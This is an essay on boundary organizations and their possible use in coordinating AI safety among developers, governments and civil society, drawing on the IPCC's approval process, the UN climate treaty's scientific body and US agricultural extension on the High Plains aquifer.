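# Boundary organizations for coordinating AI safety

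## What a boundary organization is and whom one would have to connect

A boundary organization is a body that works between two or more groups, involves people from each, and is accountable to each. David Guston, a political scientist, introduced the term at the end of the 1990s for offices and institutes that stand between scientists and politicians. Politicians want knowledge from scientists that they cannot produce themselves, and scientists want politicians to fund them and listen to them. But the two groups are accountable to different people, and each has some reason to distrust the other's account of the facts.

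AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, poses much the same difficulty but involves more parties. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), governments and civil society groups all say they want safe AI, but none of them can achieve it alone. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, observes in its annual report for 2025 that decision-makers in all three often lack essential information even about what current systems can do. Authority and trust are spread as unevenly among them as information is.

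| Group | What it holds | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | The models, internal test results, the engineers who know them best | Rules that bind competitors too; a public that believes their safety claims |
| Governments | Law, public money, intelligence about threats | Access to models; technical staff; the confidence of those affected |
| Civil society (advocacy groups, unions, universities, independent researchers) | Distance from the companies, knowledge of how AI affects people | Access, money, some way to make anyone act |

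The table makes each group look slightly better than it is. Governments also buy AI systems and compete with one another over them, and some university researchers take money from the companies they study. Still, the table shows why a shared goal does not lead to coordinated action by itself, since the people who know about a danger are often not the ones who can make others respond to it.

### From boundary work to boundary organizations

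Philosophers had long looked for what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that scientific claims are those that evidence could, in principle, refute. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) instead studied what scientists do when they need the distinction, which he called boundary work. One of his cases is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public support for science. Tyndall had two rivals for authority. The church held power over schools and universities, and the engineers' steam engines and telegraphs had persuaded many Britons that progress did not depend on scientific research. A description that set science apart from religion would not set it apart from engineering, so scientists could stress its empirical or theoretical side, its uses or its purity,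 depending on the rival. Gieryn concluded that science is "no single thing" and that its boundaries keep moving.

Later scholars widened the term to cover the continual negotiation of what counts as a technical question and what counts as a political one. Sheila Jasanoff studied the committees of scientists that advise US regulators. According to Guston's summary in *Between Politics and Science* (2000), she found that policy became harder to make where members insisted on a clean line between the science and the policy, and easier where they deliberately blurred it. Guston adds that the right amount of blurring varied from case to case and that nobody had a recipe for it. AI safety testing also mixes technical and political questions. Whoever designs a test of how much a model helps an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen must choose the pathogen, the person and the measure of help.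 The test looks technical, but these choices partly settle in advance how much help is too much, which looks like a political question.

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of a natural history museum at Berkeley, which depended on amateur collectors, trappers, a wealthy patron, university administrators and professional biologists. These people wanted different things from the museum but cooperated, partly through what Star and Griesemer named boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but sturdy enough to stay recognizably the same for all of them. Maps of California are one example. The collectors' maps showed campsites and trails, and the biologists' maps showed shaded ecological "life zones". Both had the same outline, so the two groups could work separately and still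 refer to the same ground. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, also had collectors fill in a standard form for each animal. The form covered how to record a specimen but not why, so a trapper with no interest in evolution could supply good evidence to someone who studied it. A common form for reporting AI incidents might work similarly, since a developer could use it to find faults and a regulator could use it to decide where to inspect, even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

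In Guston's view, boundary objects work only while everyone consents to use them. Blurring the line between science and politics also carries risks. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, Guston (2001) names two, the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics, in which one side unthinkingly copies the norms of the other. To keep the arrangement stable, he proposes an organization within which the two sides negotiate.

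Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, developed this idea by studying the Office of Technology Transfer at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Politicians wanted the agency's laboratories to yield useful innovations, but many of the researchers were unused to patents and commercial incentives. A patent could serve both sides because scientists can use it to establish who discovered something first, and politicians can count it as a sign that research is producing results. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) explain in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* that a working group at first negotiated each research agreement between government scientists and a private firm from scratch. The office eventually wrote a model agreement that later projects could start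 from. Guston calls this kind of template a standardized package, a term he takes from the sociologist Joan Fujimura. It combines boundary objects with common methods and is firm enough to change how people on both sides work.

The workshop report also gives Guston's definition in the form of three criteria:

1. A boundary organization provides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentives, for people to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
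2. It involves people from both sides of the boundary, together with professionals who often mediate between them.
3. It exists at the frontier between the two social worlds of politics and science, and it has distinct lines of accountability to each.

### Why answer to two masters

Guston wants a boundary organization to have two bosses, which most organizations try to avoid. His reasons come from principal-agent theory, an economic account of what happens when one party acts for another. The principal needs a task done but cannot do it, so an agent does it for reasons of its own. A boundary organization's principal is a party that delegates a task to it, supplies its money or authority, and can withdraw them.

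Delegation commonly fails in two ways. Economists call the first adverse selection. It arises before the deal, when the principal cannot tell which agent is the right one, as when the people keenest to buy health insurance are those most likely to fall ill. The second, moral hazard, arises after the deal, because the principal cannot see what the agent does and the deal itself may reward the wrong behavior. Fire insurance, for example, gives an owner a reason to burn the building down. The usual remedies for both problems are incentives and monitoring.

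Research suffers badly from both problems, because scientists know things about their work that their funders do not. Guston quotes the geologist John Wesley Powell, who told a commission of the US Congress in 1884 that it was "impossible to directly restrict or control" scientific operations by law, because the researchers had to keep modifying them. A frontier AI developer could say much the same today. A government that asks a developer to test its own model cannot easily judge whether the testers are competent or share its view of what is dangerous. Once testing starts, the government cannot see whether they searched thoroughly or stopped when the results were reassuring.

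A body in the middle is also an agent, so these problems remain, but its incentives change. If it depends on only one principal, it will drift toward what that principal likes to hear. The other side will then discount its findings, making them of little use even to the principal who paid for them, at least for persuading anyone else. If it needs something from each side that it cannot replace, it would lose one side's support by slanting a study toward the other, so its safest course is to produce work that both can use. Guston and colleagues call this solution "almost Madisonian", after the American constitutional idea of setting interests against each other. Their example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995 and, on this account, owed its neutrality to a governing board of Democrats and Republicans. The opposed principals there were two political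 parties rather than politics and science. The mechanism seems to need opposed principals who can each hurt the body, whatever divides them.

That condition is hard to meet. If one principal can manage without the body and the other cannot, only the first can credibly threaten to leave, and the body is likely to be captured, meaning it serves one principal at the expense of the others. Having two patrons does not always prevent this. Research councils in Europe draw on both the state and the scientific community, and the science policy scholar Arie Rip argued that this left them relatively independent of either. But Guston, citing Rip's own work, notes that the degree to which scientists had captured these councils varied greatly between countries. William Clark, a Harvard scholar of environmental policy who took part in the workshop, wanted outside reviewers to check whether one principal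 had "stolen the agenda", though he considered such review one of the harder things to design.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A boundary organization can survive by satisfying its two principals, but that does not ensure that anyone uses its work. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) compared water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international crop breeding, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. They concluded that information must be salient, credible and legitimate before people will act on it. Salient information is relevant to the choices its users face, which includes arriving in time. Credible information is technically trustworthy. Legitimate information is produced in a way that those affected accept as fair. Different audiences may judge the same information differently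 on all three. For example, a state's water planners may trust the state geologists whom local landowners dismiss for not knowing the land.

On this view, each attribute must reach a threshold, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Raising one can also lower another. In conventional plant-breeding programs, scientists excluded farmers because they feared that involving them would make field trials impossible to standardize and the results less credible. The trials stayed credible, but the crops lacked qualities that farmers wanted, such as taste and storage life, and did not suit local conditions. This made the work less salient, and it was also less legitimate because nobody had consulted the farmers.

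The three can also support each other. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* (2026) describes regional hubs supplying satellite data that gained legitimacy from their host institutions and credibility from leading scientists, and whose services stayed relevant because users helped design them. It is less certain than the language of thresholds suggests that this pattern holds in general. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), an article on the same framework, claims only that efforts which attend to all three together are more likely to be effective.

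For AI, the sharpest tension is probably between credibility and legitimacy. A team with full access to an unreleased model can run the most thorough tests, but if it works for the developer or under a confidentiality agreement, outsiders have to trust the process without being able to check it. Publishing everything would let them check, but it would also reveal trade secrets to competitors and, for some tests, give instructions to attackers.

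### Bodies that resemble a boundary organization

A regulator can compel companies, and it answers to a legislature and the courts. The companies may lobby it or sue it, but they did not delegate its task and cannot withdraw its mandate. Boundary organizations mostly lack the power to compel, and Clark said the good ones do not even tell users what to do with the findings. He drew this from five cases that the workshop had chosen as likely examples, and Guston described the exercise as a plausibility check rather than a test of the idea. If Clark is right, though, a boundary organization cannot bring about coordinated action on AI safety unless somebody else acts on what it produces.

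A trade association also has members with conflicting interests, but they all come from industry. It may invite officials and critics to its meetings and let them speak freely, but they cannot cut its budget or replace its director. A think tank may inform every side while being accountable only to its own board and funders.

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) treats that distance as an advantage. It explains why no existing institution provides shared facts about AI by pointing to weaknesses in each kind of host. Government bodies are politically fragile: the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it. University centers are exposed to campus politics, as when Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and bodies that depend on industry money tend toward consensus. The paper proposes a freestanding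 center with an irrevocable endowment, far from any political capital, so that no funder can influence the research. This is close to the opposite of Guston's design, which gets its stability from dependence on both sides. An endowed center would be much harder to shut down or capture, which would protect its credibility, but its work may be less salient to developers and governments. Because neither would have any hold over the center, a developer would have no particular reason to show it a confidential model, and a government would have no particular reason to wait for its findings.

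Summits bring the sides together, but only for a few days, and they have no standing staff to continue mediating afterward. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, civil society and academics, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Global Partners Digital, a civil society group, came away from the India AI Impact Summit in early 2026 uneasy about the host government's closeness to the technology companies and unsure where progress could happen next, according to its *The AI Governance Void* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* sensibly proposes judging the Geneva dialogue by the durable mechanisms it leaves behind rather than by its final declaration.

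### A third side, and rivals on one of them

The political scientist Clark Miller raised two objections to Guston's theory, and both have more force in AI safety. At the workshop where Guston presented the theory, Miller objected that it treated science and politics as two fairly uniform domains, although institutions within each can differ dramatically. He also thought it made boundary organizations look weaker than they are, since an organization that decides what to measure, and how, has real power over both domains.

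Connecting only developers and governments would leave out civil society. Charles Powers, who co-led the creation of the Health Effects Institute, a body that the US government and the car industry fund jointly, told the same workshop that environmental groups, local communities and the car workers' union also had to be involved, and that the institute took a long time to learn how. Civil society groups supply little money and no legal authority, so under a strict reading they are often not principals. They can withdraw their endorsement, but that matters only to a body that needs the public to believe it. Giving an advocacy group a seat on an advisory board without the power to block anything meets Guston's requirement of participation but not his requirement of accountability. With three principals, two can also side against the third. Developers and a government could, for instance, agree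 on secrecy and be content with a body that the public cannot check.

The developers are also rivals, and no company speaks for the others. Whatever a body learns about one company's model would be valuable to the rest, so each has a reason to withhold information. Each gains when its competitors slow down for safety and loses when it slows down itself, so a company can sincerely support a common rule and still prefer to be the last to follow it. Companies disagree about which measure to use, too. Clark described the general problem at the workshop, saying that each side may be happy for technical knowledge to settle a dispute as long as it is *its own* technical knowledge. Star and Griesemer had seen something similar at the museum, where people from several worlds each tried to make their own work the point through which everyone else had to pass. Their picture of cooperation, in which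 many parties translate for one another at once, fits AI better than a single boundary with two sides.

Rivalry among developers might even help, since the reasoning about opposed principals suggests that several competitors, each able to walk out, could keep a body from serving any one of them. But rivalry would not stop the body from serving all of them against everyone else.

Four questions make these points checkable for any boundary organization, whether it deals with climate, crops or AI. First, who pays for it? The answer usually identifies the principals, whatever the founding documents call them. Second, who can veto its work, appointments or publications? A party that funds the body but has no veto has less control than it seems to, and a party that holds the only veto may already have captured the body. Third, what does it produce, and can groups that disagree all use the product?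 Fourth, what did anyone do differently as a result? This last question is the hardest to answer and the easiest to skip. Clark granted that successful boundary organizations change what scientists study, but left open whether they change what the users of that science decide.

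## Climate assessment: the IPCC and the treaty's scientific body

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is probably the best-known body linking scientists and governments, and the designers of both the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI used it as a model. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988. Every five to seven years it publishes an assessment of existing climate research, written largely by volunteer scientists, but it does no research of its own. Nearly 200 governments belong to the panel and fund it, and any one of them can hold up almost any decision. The scientists have no vote, but the governments depend on them to write the assessments.

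### How the panel makes a report

The IPCC's three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways of limiting it. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), each report begins with a meeting to draft an outline. Governments, accredited observer organizations and the panel's elected officers (its Bureau) nominate the people who attend. The governments then decide whether to commission the report and settle its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

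Governments and observers nominate authors, but the Bureau of the working group chooses among them and may add experts whom nobody nominated. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, and a mix of new and returning authors. The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature. Where scientists disagree and both views have significant support, the authors must describe both.

Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second draft, and each government sends a single set of comments. Two to four review editors for each chapter oversee how the authors respond. Once the governments have accepted the report, the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can check what changes a government asked for and whether they were made.

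Governments *accept* the full report, which means that they judge it comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating each line. Its cover must state that they did not approve it in detail. They *approve* the Summary for Policymakers line by line. This short document is the part that most officials and journalists read.

The political scientist Kari De Pryck watched the IPCC's plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck writes that governments start shaping a report at the outline stage, when some oil-producing countries have opposed even the term "fossil fuel". The report's authors then write on their own, but they learn from governments' review comments which sentences will cause trouble, and some censor themselves as a result.

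An approval session usually lasts a week. The authors sit on a podium and defend each sentence while delegates propose changes. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they talk to the authors in an informal huddle at the back of the room. If many are unhappy, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group, a separate meeting led by two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. If that also fails, the panel can record the disagreement in a footnote naming the countries that object, or delete the text. Delegates dislike having their country named, which makes deletion tempting.

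### What governments cut in Berlin

In April 2014, some 195 delegations met in Berlin to approve the mitigation working group's summary, which condensed more than 2,000 pages into 33. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had co-led the chapter on international cooperation and drafted the matching section of the summary. Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, gives an unusually exact account of what happened to that section.

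The plenary reached the section at about ten on Friday night, after most of a week of long sessions. Delegates would not discuss it in plenary, so the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. Several of the group's delegates, perhaps most, introduced themselves as negotiators in the UN climate talks, which meant they were editing an appraisal of agreements they themselves negotiated. More than once, one or two countries' objections were enough to remove a sentence. At about three in the morning, the plenary approved a version that had lost almost 75% of the draft, including nearly all the examples. In a follow-up, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, Stavins explained that the deleted passages clashed with governments' negotiating positions and that the governments had not questioned the science.

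The working group's three co-chairs answered Stavins in a letter, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the final text. They wrote that the text recorded what governments could accept for now, but granted that scientists would have liked the agreement to go much further. Both sides accepted that the deletions did not affect the underlying chapters or the Technical Summary, a longer digest that governments do not review line by line.

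So governments could remove true statements from the summary but could not easily add false ones. De Pryck notes that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the panel to severe criticism. The chapters are even better protected, but the rules let lead authors revise an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the summary, provided they list the changes in writing.

Authors can also threaten to resign, as they did when delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from another report in the same assessment. According to the philosopher John Broome, who was one of them, the threat made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative", and the two camps reached agreement the next day. Guston's theory predicts this kind of stability, in which each side can hurt the body by leaving. But authors can hardly threaten to resign over every sentence, while a delegate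 can easily object to each one.

### The treaty's own scientific body

The IPCC assesses climate research but does not decide what the members of the climate treaty do with it. That treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, created the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA) to give its members timely advice on science and technology. SBSTA consists of government representatives "competent in the relevant field of expertise". Clark Miller, who studied it for the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, found that it was more like a legislative subcommittee than a committee of experts. Its delegates mostly ask other bodies for advice, judge how useful that advice is to the treaty, and report their judgment to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing assembly.

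Miller calls this work hybrid management. A hybrid, a term he borrows from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, is something that mixes facts and values so thoroughly that neither scientists nor politicians can deal with it alone. Miller's main example is the national greenhouse gas inventory, a country's official count of its emissions. Somebody must decide how to measure emissions, and also what a country has to measure, which is partly a question of who should answer for what. The first activity in hybrid management is *hybridization*, which means making a hybrid acceptable to both experts and officials. SBSTA did this by bringing the two groups together and helping them negotiate common counting methods.

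*Deconstruction* means taking a scientific claim apart to expose its assumptions. SBSTA works by consensus, so any country can stall an issue, and even a small group of skeptics gets a hearing. Miller considers this useful because it reveals hidden value judgments before they cause a dispute. But the same rule also helps a country that only wants to obstruct, and an outsider may find it hard to distinguish obstruction from sincere skepticism.

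Someone then has to decide who does which part of the work, which Miller calls *boundary demarcation and maintenance*. For inventories, this meant dividing decisions among expert groups, the IPCC, SBSTA, national governments and the Conference of the Parties, and revising the division when necessary. Occasionally SBSTA declared a particular choice scientific or political and assigned it to a suitable institution. Latour calls this *purification*, although Miller stresses that the choice remains a mixture of science and politics however it is labeled. The institutions also have to coordinate with one another, so SBSTA negotiated joint work programs with the IPCC.

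The last activity is *warranting credibility*, which means giving audiences with different standards of proof a reason to believe the same numbers. SBSTA tried to do this for inventories in several ways. It left some choices of method to each country, on the theory that a government knows what its own public will trust. It let delegates and experts bargain over standards in private, and it adopted rules by consensus so that collective agreement would make them more credible. It also asked IPCC experts for default methods, which each country had to compare with its own.

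Miller's model describes one organization, so it cannot show that these activities produce better policy, but it does show that they can be divided among several bodies. The IPCC could stay out of most of the bargaining over inventories because that bargaining could take place in SBSTA. Under a similar division for AI, scientists might work out how to measure a model's contribution to a cyberattack, while a separate forum of governments, developers and civil society decides how large a contribution a developer must report.

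### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's review system failed to correct an error in its 2007 assessment. The working group on impacts wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, a date that glaciologists knew to be far too early. The date came from an environmental group's report, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the authors kept it. The claim appeared in a regional chapter and not in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments never examined it line by line.

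When the mistake became news in the winter of 2009–10, the panel responded slowly and badly to the criticism. The UN Secretary-General and the panel's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review its procedures. The review was the kind of outside check that William Clark had wanted for boundary organizations, but it happened only because of the scandal.

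In its August 2010 report, the council judged the assessment process a success overall but was much more critical of the panel's management. The full panel met about once a year, the Bureau met too rarely to fill the gap, and nobody had clear authority to act between meetings, for example to correct an error. The council recommended an executive committee that included people from outside the panel, a full-time executive director, a chair who served for only one assessment, and a conflict-of-interest policy. It also called for stricter enforcement of the review rules, with review editors making sure that authors dealt with serious objections, and for clearer handling of sources that had not been peer-reviewed.

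The governments accepted much of this. They set up an executive committee in 2011, but filled it with the panel's own officers and left out the independent members the council had asked for. At Kampala later that year, the IPCC (2011) revised several of its rules, including those on the transparency of reviews and the conduct of approval sessions. The IPCC's record of its 2012 session also includes a conflict-of-interest policy and rules for electing the Bureau. The panel now has a written protocol for investigating alleged errors. These reforms dealt with mistakes by scientists and with slow management. They did not change the governments' veto over the summary, which Stavins encountered in 2014.

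### Shared findings and rising emissions

The IPCC has done well at producing work that opposed parties can use. Governments that agree on little else negotiate from the same estimates of warming, and they report their emissions in categories that the panel's methodology reports define. An emissions inventory is a boundary object much like the museum's specimen forms, since a finance ministry planning a carbon tax and a campaigner publicly criticizing that ministry can both use it.

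The accounting has gaps, however. Yona (2025) points out in *Emissions Omissions* that every law to reduce emissions depends on a way of counting them, yet hardly anyone scrutinizes how governments and companies count. For example, no country's total includes emissions from international shipping and aviation, and some global estimates include wildfires while others leave them out. A common reporting format makes numbers look comparable even where they are not, and it takes specialists to notice the differences.

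The world now emits roughly 50% more greenhouse gas each year than it did in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. Emissions might have grown faster without the assessments, though nobody can test this. Some rich countries have made real cuts, and well over a hundred governments have declared net-zero targets. But more than three decades of agreed findings were clearly not enough to bring global emissions down, because the panel is not allowed to recommend policies and neither it nor SBSTA can make a government burn less coal. The most visible change was that governments counted their emissions in a common way and argued from a common text.

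### Does approval bind governments or dilute the findings?

Defenders of line-by-line approval say it makes the findings hard for governments to disown. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the assessment because they had approved it. Chan, Carraro and colleagues (2016), including both Stavins and one of the co-chairs who had answered him, stress the panel's official status and call it the most visible line of communication between scholars and policymakers. A summary written by scientists alone might be bolder, but any government could dismiss it as the scientists' own opinion.

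Governments' ownership of the findings is looser than Pachauri suggested. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. De Pryck recounts that it then had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the treaty conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report, because others might use it to call for more stringent action. Their refusal shows that approval does not commit a government to act, but it also suggests that they thought the text carried some weight.

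Approving the summaries may bind governments more through how other people use them. Civil society groups have begun to cite the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, where a government would find it awkward to dispute a sentence that its own delegates had approved.

Other episodes besides Stavins's one night support the case that approval dilutes the findings. At the same Berlin session, delegates fought over a graph that sorted emissions by countries' income. In the panel's early years, observers saw the United States and Saudi Arabia repeatedly steer debate toward the remaining uncertainties. Still, De Pryck finds that most government comments make the summary clearer. Strong statements also get through. In 2021, every government present approved a sentence calling human influence on the warming climate "unequivocal".

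The approval process seems to damage findings most when they judge the governments that must approve them or affect a deal those governments are about to make. Governments will agree on how much the planet has warmed, but they resist findings on whether their own treaties have worked. A similar procedure for AI would probably produce solid statements about what models can do in general, but very weak ones about whether a particular developer or government had kept its promises.

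De Pryck reports two proposed remedies. One is to publicize the chapters and Technical Summaries more, because governments have less chance to tone them down. The other is to study the most disputed political questions outside the IPCC, in a separate process free of government influence. The first would cost little, but a technical summary that few officials read is a weak substitute for a short summary that all governments have approved.

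### A deadlock over dates, and a principal that leaves

Governments can also weaken a report by delaying it. Since January 2024, the panel's members have been unable to agree when to publish the three main volumes of its seventh assessment, which is now under way. The dispute concerns the global stocktake, a review under the Paris Agreement of whether countries' combined efforts are enough. The technical phase of the second stocktake closes in June 2028, and the stocktake ends at the climate summit late that year.

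*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) explains that one side wants all three volumes in 2028 so that they can inform the stocktake. The other side replies that the panel selected the authors only in August 2025, that less than three years is too short, and that fitting science to a political calendar politicizes it. Either position can be sincere. But in *UN fails to agree on climate science report* (The Brussels Times, 2026), France's climate envoy said that some countries were pressing for delay and warned of "costly lost time".

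At a session in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four before the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under every option, only the physical science volume would appear before the stocktake's technical phase closes. The options differ mainly in whether the volumes on impacts and mitigation come out before or after the summit. This timing matters a good deal for salience, since even a credible report is of little use to decision-makers if it arrives after they have decided.

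The quarrel also nearly left the panel without funding. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that scientists working on the assessment wrote an open letter about the timetable and a shortage of money. Governments met again online in the first week of December, agreed on money for 2027 and postponed the timetable talks again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the budget was only partial and narrowly saved the panel from a financial "precipice".

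In February 2025 the United States, long one of the IPCC's largest funders, kept its delegation from a session in Hangzhou and cut off the staff who supported the mitigation working group, which an American scientist co-chaired. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the panel and the climate treaty, along with dozens of other international bodies.

The IPCC's procedures define its members as the countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, so leaving the IPCC in practice means not attending and not paying. The panel lost US money and staff, but it kept access to American science because observer organizations can also nominate authors. In 2025 a group of US universities nominated experts this way when their government would not.

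The US withdrawal also removed one veto, but it did not end the deadlock over dates. That dispute had begun a year before the US stayed away from the Hangzhou meeting, and it continued because the panel needs unanimous consent for its budget and timetable, so any remaining government could still block a decision. It is too early to say how much harm the withdrawal will do, since the volumes are still being written and the 2027 budget is only partial. So far, though, the panel has coped better with losing a powerful member than with disagreement among those that stayed.

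## Agricultural extension in the United States and the developing world

Agricultural extension brings research findings to working farmers year-round, whereas the IPCC publishes periodic assessments. In the United States, extension services have kept an agent in or near almost every county for about a century. Many Americans' only contact with a boundary organization has been asking that agent about a problem such as dying corn.

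### Colleges, research stations and county agents

Congress built the US extension system in three steps. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states federal land to sell to fund colleges of agriculture and mechanical arts, known as land-grant colleges. These colleges had little organized research to teach from, so in 1887 Congress began funding agricultural experiment stations in the states. Farmers who never enrolled still had no easy way to learn what the stations found. Some states and counties hired agents to tell them, and in 1914 the Smith-Lever Act turned these local efforts into a national Cooperative Extension Service to spread "useful and practical information" about agriculture and home economics and encourage people to apply it.

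The service is called "cooperative" because federal, state and county governments run it and pay for it together. The National Research Council's *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1996) puts the federal share of funding at 29% ($439 million) in 1995, down from 42% twenty years earlier. By 1995, a federal withdrawal would have hurt the service badly but probably not ended it.

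The land-grant college employs the county agent, but an elected county committee helps set the agent's priorities and can recommend that the college hire or fire an agent. The agent therefore answers to both, as Guston's theory requires, and carries information in both directions. Agents turn general findings into advice for a particular place, run field trials in which farmers take part, and tell researchers which problems farmers want solved.

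### Water on the High Plains

David Cash, then at Harvard, tested the idea of boundary organizations on a problem that no single level of government could handle. The High Plains aquifer, also called the Ogallala, lies under parts of eight states in a dry region that grows corn, wheat and cotton. The area farmers irrigated from groundwater grew almost sevenfold between 1949 and 1990. *Assessing and Addressing Cross-Scale Environmental Risks* (Cash 1998) reports that the aquifer declined by as much as half in some places between 1940 and 1995. It refills slowly, so each farmer's pumping leaves less for the neighbors. Pumping in Nebraska does not lower the water in Texas, though, so much of the remedy has to be local even if the science covers the whole region.

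Cash's full study of Kansas, Nebraska and Texas, which he summarized for the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, drew on more than 80 interviews with scientists, officials, extension agents and farmers, a survey of 220 county agents, and water and irrigation data from nine counties. The agents talked mostly to farmers and other extension staff, but they were also often in contact with scientists at nearby research stations and the state college, who in turn had links to federal researchers. When the states set up local districts to manage groundwater, extension already had a network of people who trusted one another, and it helped connect the new managers with university and federal scientists.

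Cash (2000), in *'In Order to Aid in Diffusing Useful and Practical Information...'*, credits boundary organizations with six contributions to managing the aquifer:

1. They helped to negotiate the boundary between science and decision-making.
2. They were accountable to people on both sides of it.
3. They passed information across it.
4. They coordinated the production of new information, including who should study what.
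5. They let each level of government do what it did best. The US Geological Survey (USGS), a federal agency, had the computers and the modelers, for example, while a local district knew its own wells.
6. They encouraged adaptive management, which means revising rules as new measurements come in.

Cash added to Guston's theory the idea that a boundary organization can also connect local, state and national governments, which often disagree about what the problem is.

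### A groundwater model and a pumping limit

Aquifer models worked as boundary objects. Cash and colleagues describe how a water district and a county agent in southwest Nebraska brokered one such model. Farmers and state managers asked the questions, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. The USGS contributed modeling and peer review, university researchers added economics and crop science, and the district's technicians measured the wells.

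Their account does not name the district, but the Upper Republican Natural Resources District in southwestern Nebraska fits the description, and its first model shows what such a product can do. Farmers there irrigated about 50,000 acres in 1965. By 1975 they irrigated more than 250,000 because of the center pivot, a long sprinkler arm that rotates around a fixed point. Water levels in the wells began to fall. The district's elected board, made up almost entirely of irrigators, paid for a model to explain the decline and predict future water levels.

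Eric Lappala of the USGS built the groundwater model in cooperation with the Upper Republican Natural Resources District and the University of Nebraska. Electricity cooperatives supplied records of how much power the pumps used, and local drillers described what they had found underground. Lappala (1978), in *Quantitative Hydrogeology of the Upper Republican Natural Resources District, Southwest Nebraska*, compared two scenarios. If farmers kept drilling at the recent rate, the water table would fall by as much as 140 feet in two areas by 2000, and three creeks would lose their groundwater supply entirely by about 1992. If nobody drilled another well after 1975, the creeks would still lose more than 90% of that supply. Yet the total volume of groundwater would shrink by less than 4% in either case. People could draw very different conclusions from these results, depending on whether they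 cared about the creeks, the cost of pumping from a deeper well, or the chance of the aquifer running dry, but they were all arguing from the same model.

Stephenson (1996), in *Groundwater Management in Nebraska*, recounts what the district did with it. A state law of 1975 let a district regulate pumping, but only if it first asked the state to declare it a control area. The model showed that irrigation was causing the decline and that even halving water use would not restore the balance. The district made the request, and the state agreed in 1977. (Lappala's final report came out in June 1978, so the board must have relied on earlier results. He had also written the work up as a master's thesis in 1977.)

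In 1978 the board ordered a meter for every high-capacity well, which made the district the first on the Great Plains to meter all its irrigation wells. In the townships where the aquifer was falling fastest, new wells had to be 3,300 feet apart instead of the 600 feet that state law required. The board also limited how much each well could draw. From 1983 to 1987 an irrigator with a center pivot could apply a total of 80 inches of water per acre, and the board lowered the limit to 75 inches and then 72.5 in the next two periods.

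Nobody had measured pumping before the rules, so Stephenson judges their effect by the flow of Frenchman Creek, which is fed by groundwater. After allowing for rainfall, he found that the flow declined about three times as fast between 1968 and 1979 as between 1980 and 1992. He takes this as evidence that the rules worked, although high interest rates and low crop prices also discouraged drilling in the 1980s. The rules did not end the depletion. *Managing the aquifer means finding a balance*, a report on a later water conference in the local newspaper, the Imperial Republican, says that the district is one of only two in Nebraska where groundwater is lower than before irrigation began. The district (URNRD) has since applied for a grant to build a new model to compare possible pumping limits.

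### What the High Plains comparison can prove

Several Texas districts, by contrast, had no close ties to university researchers, the USGS or state managers. By the late 1990s they had realized that they needed to restrict pumping, but without those ties they had no model to persuade their voters and no good way to tell which restrictions would work.

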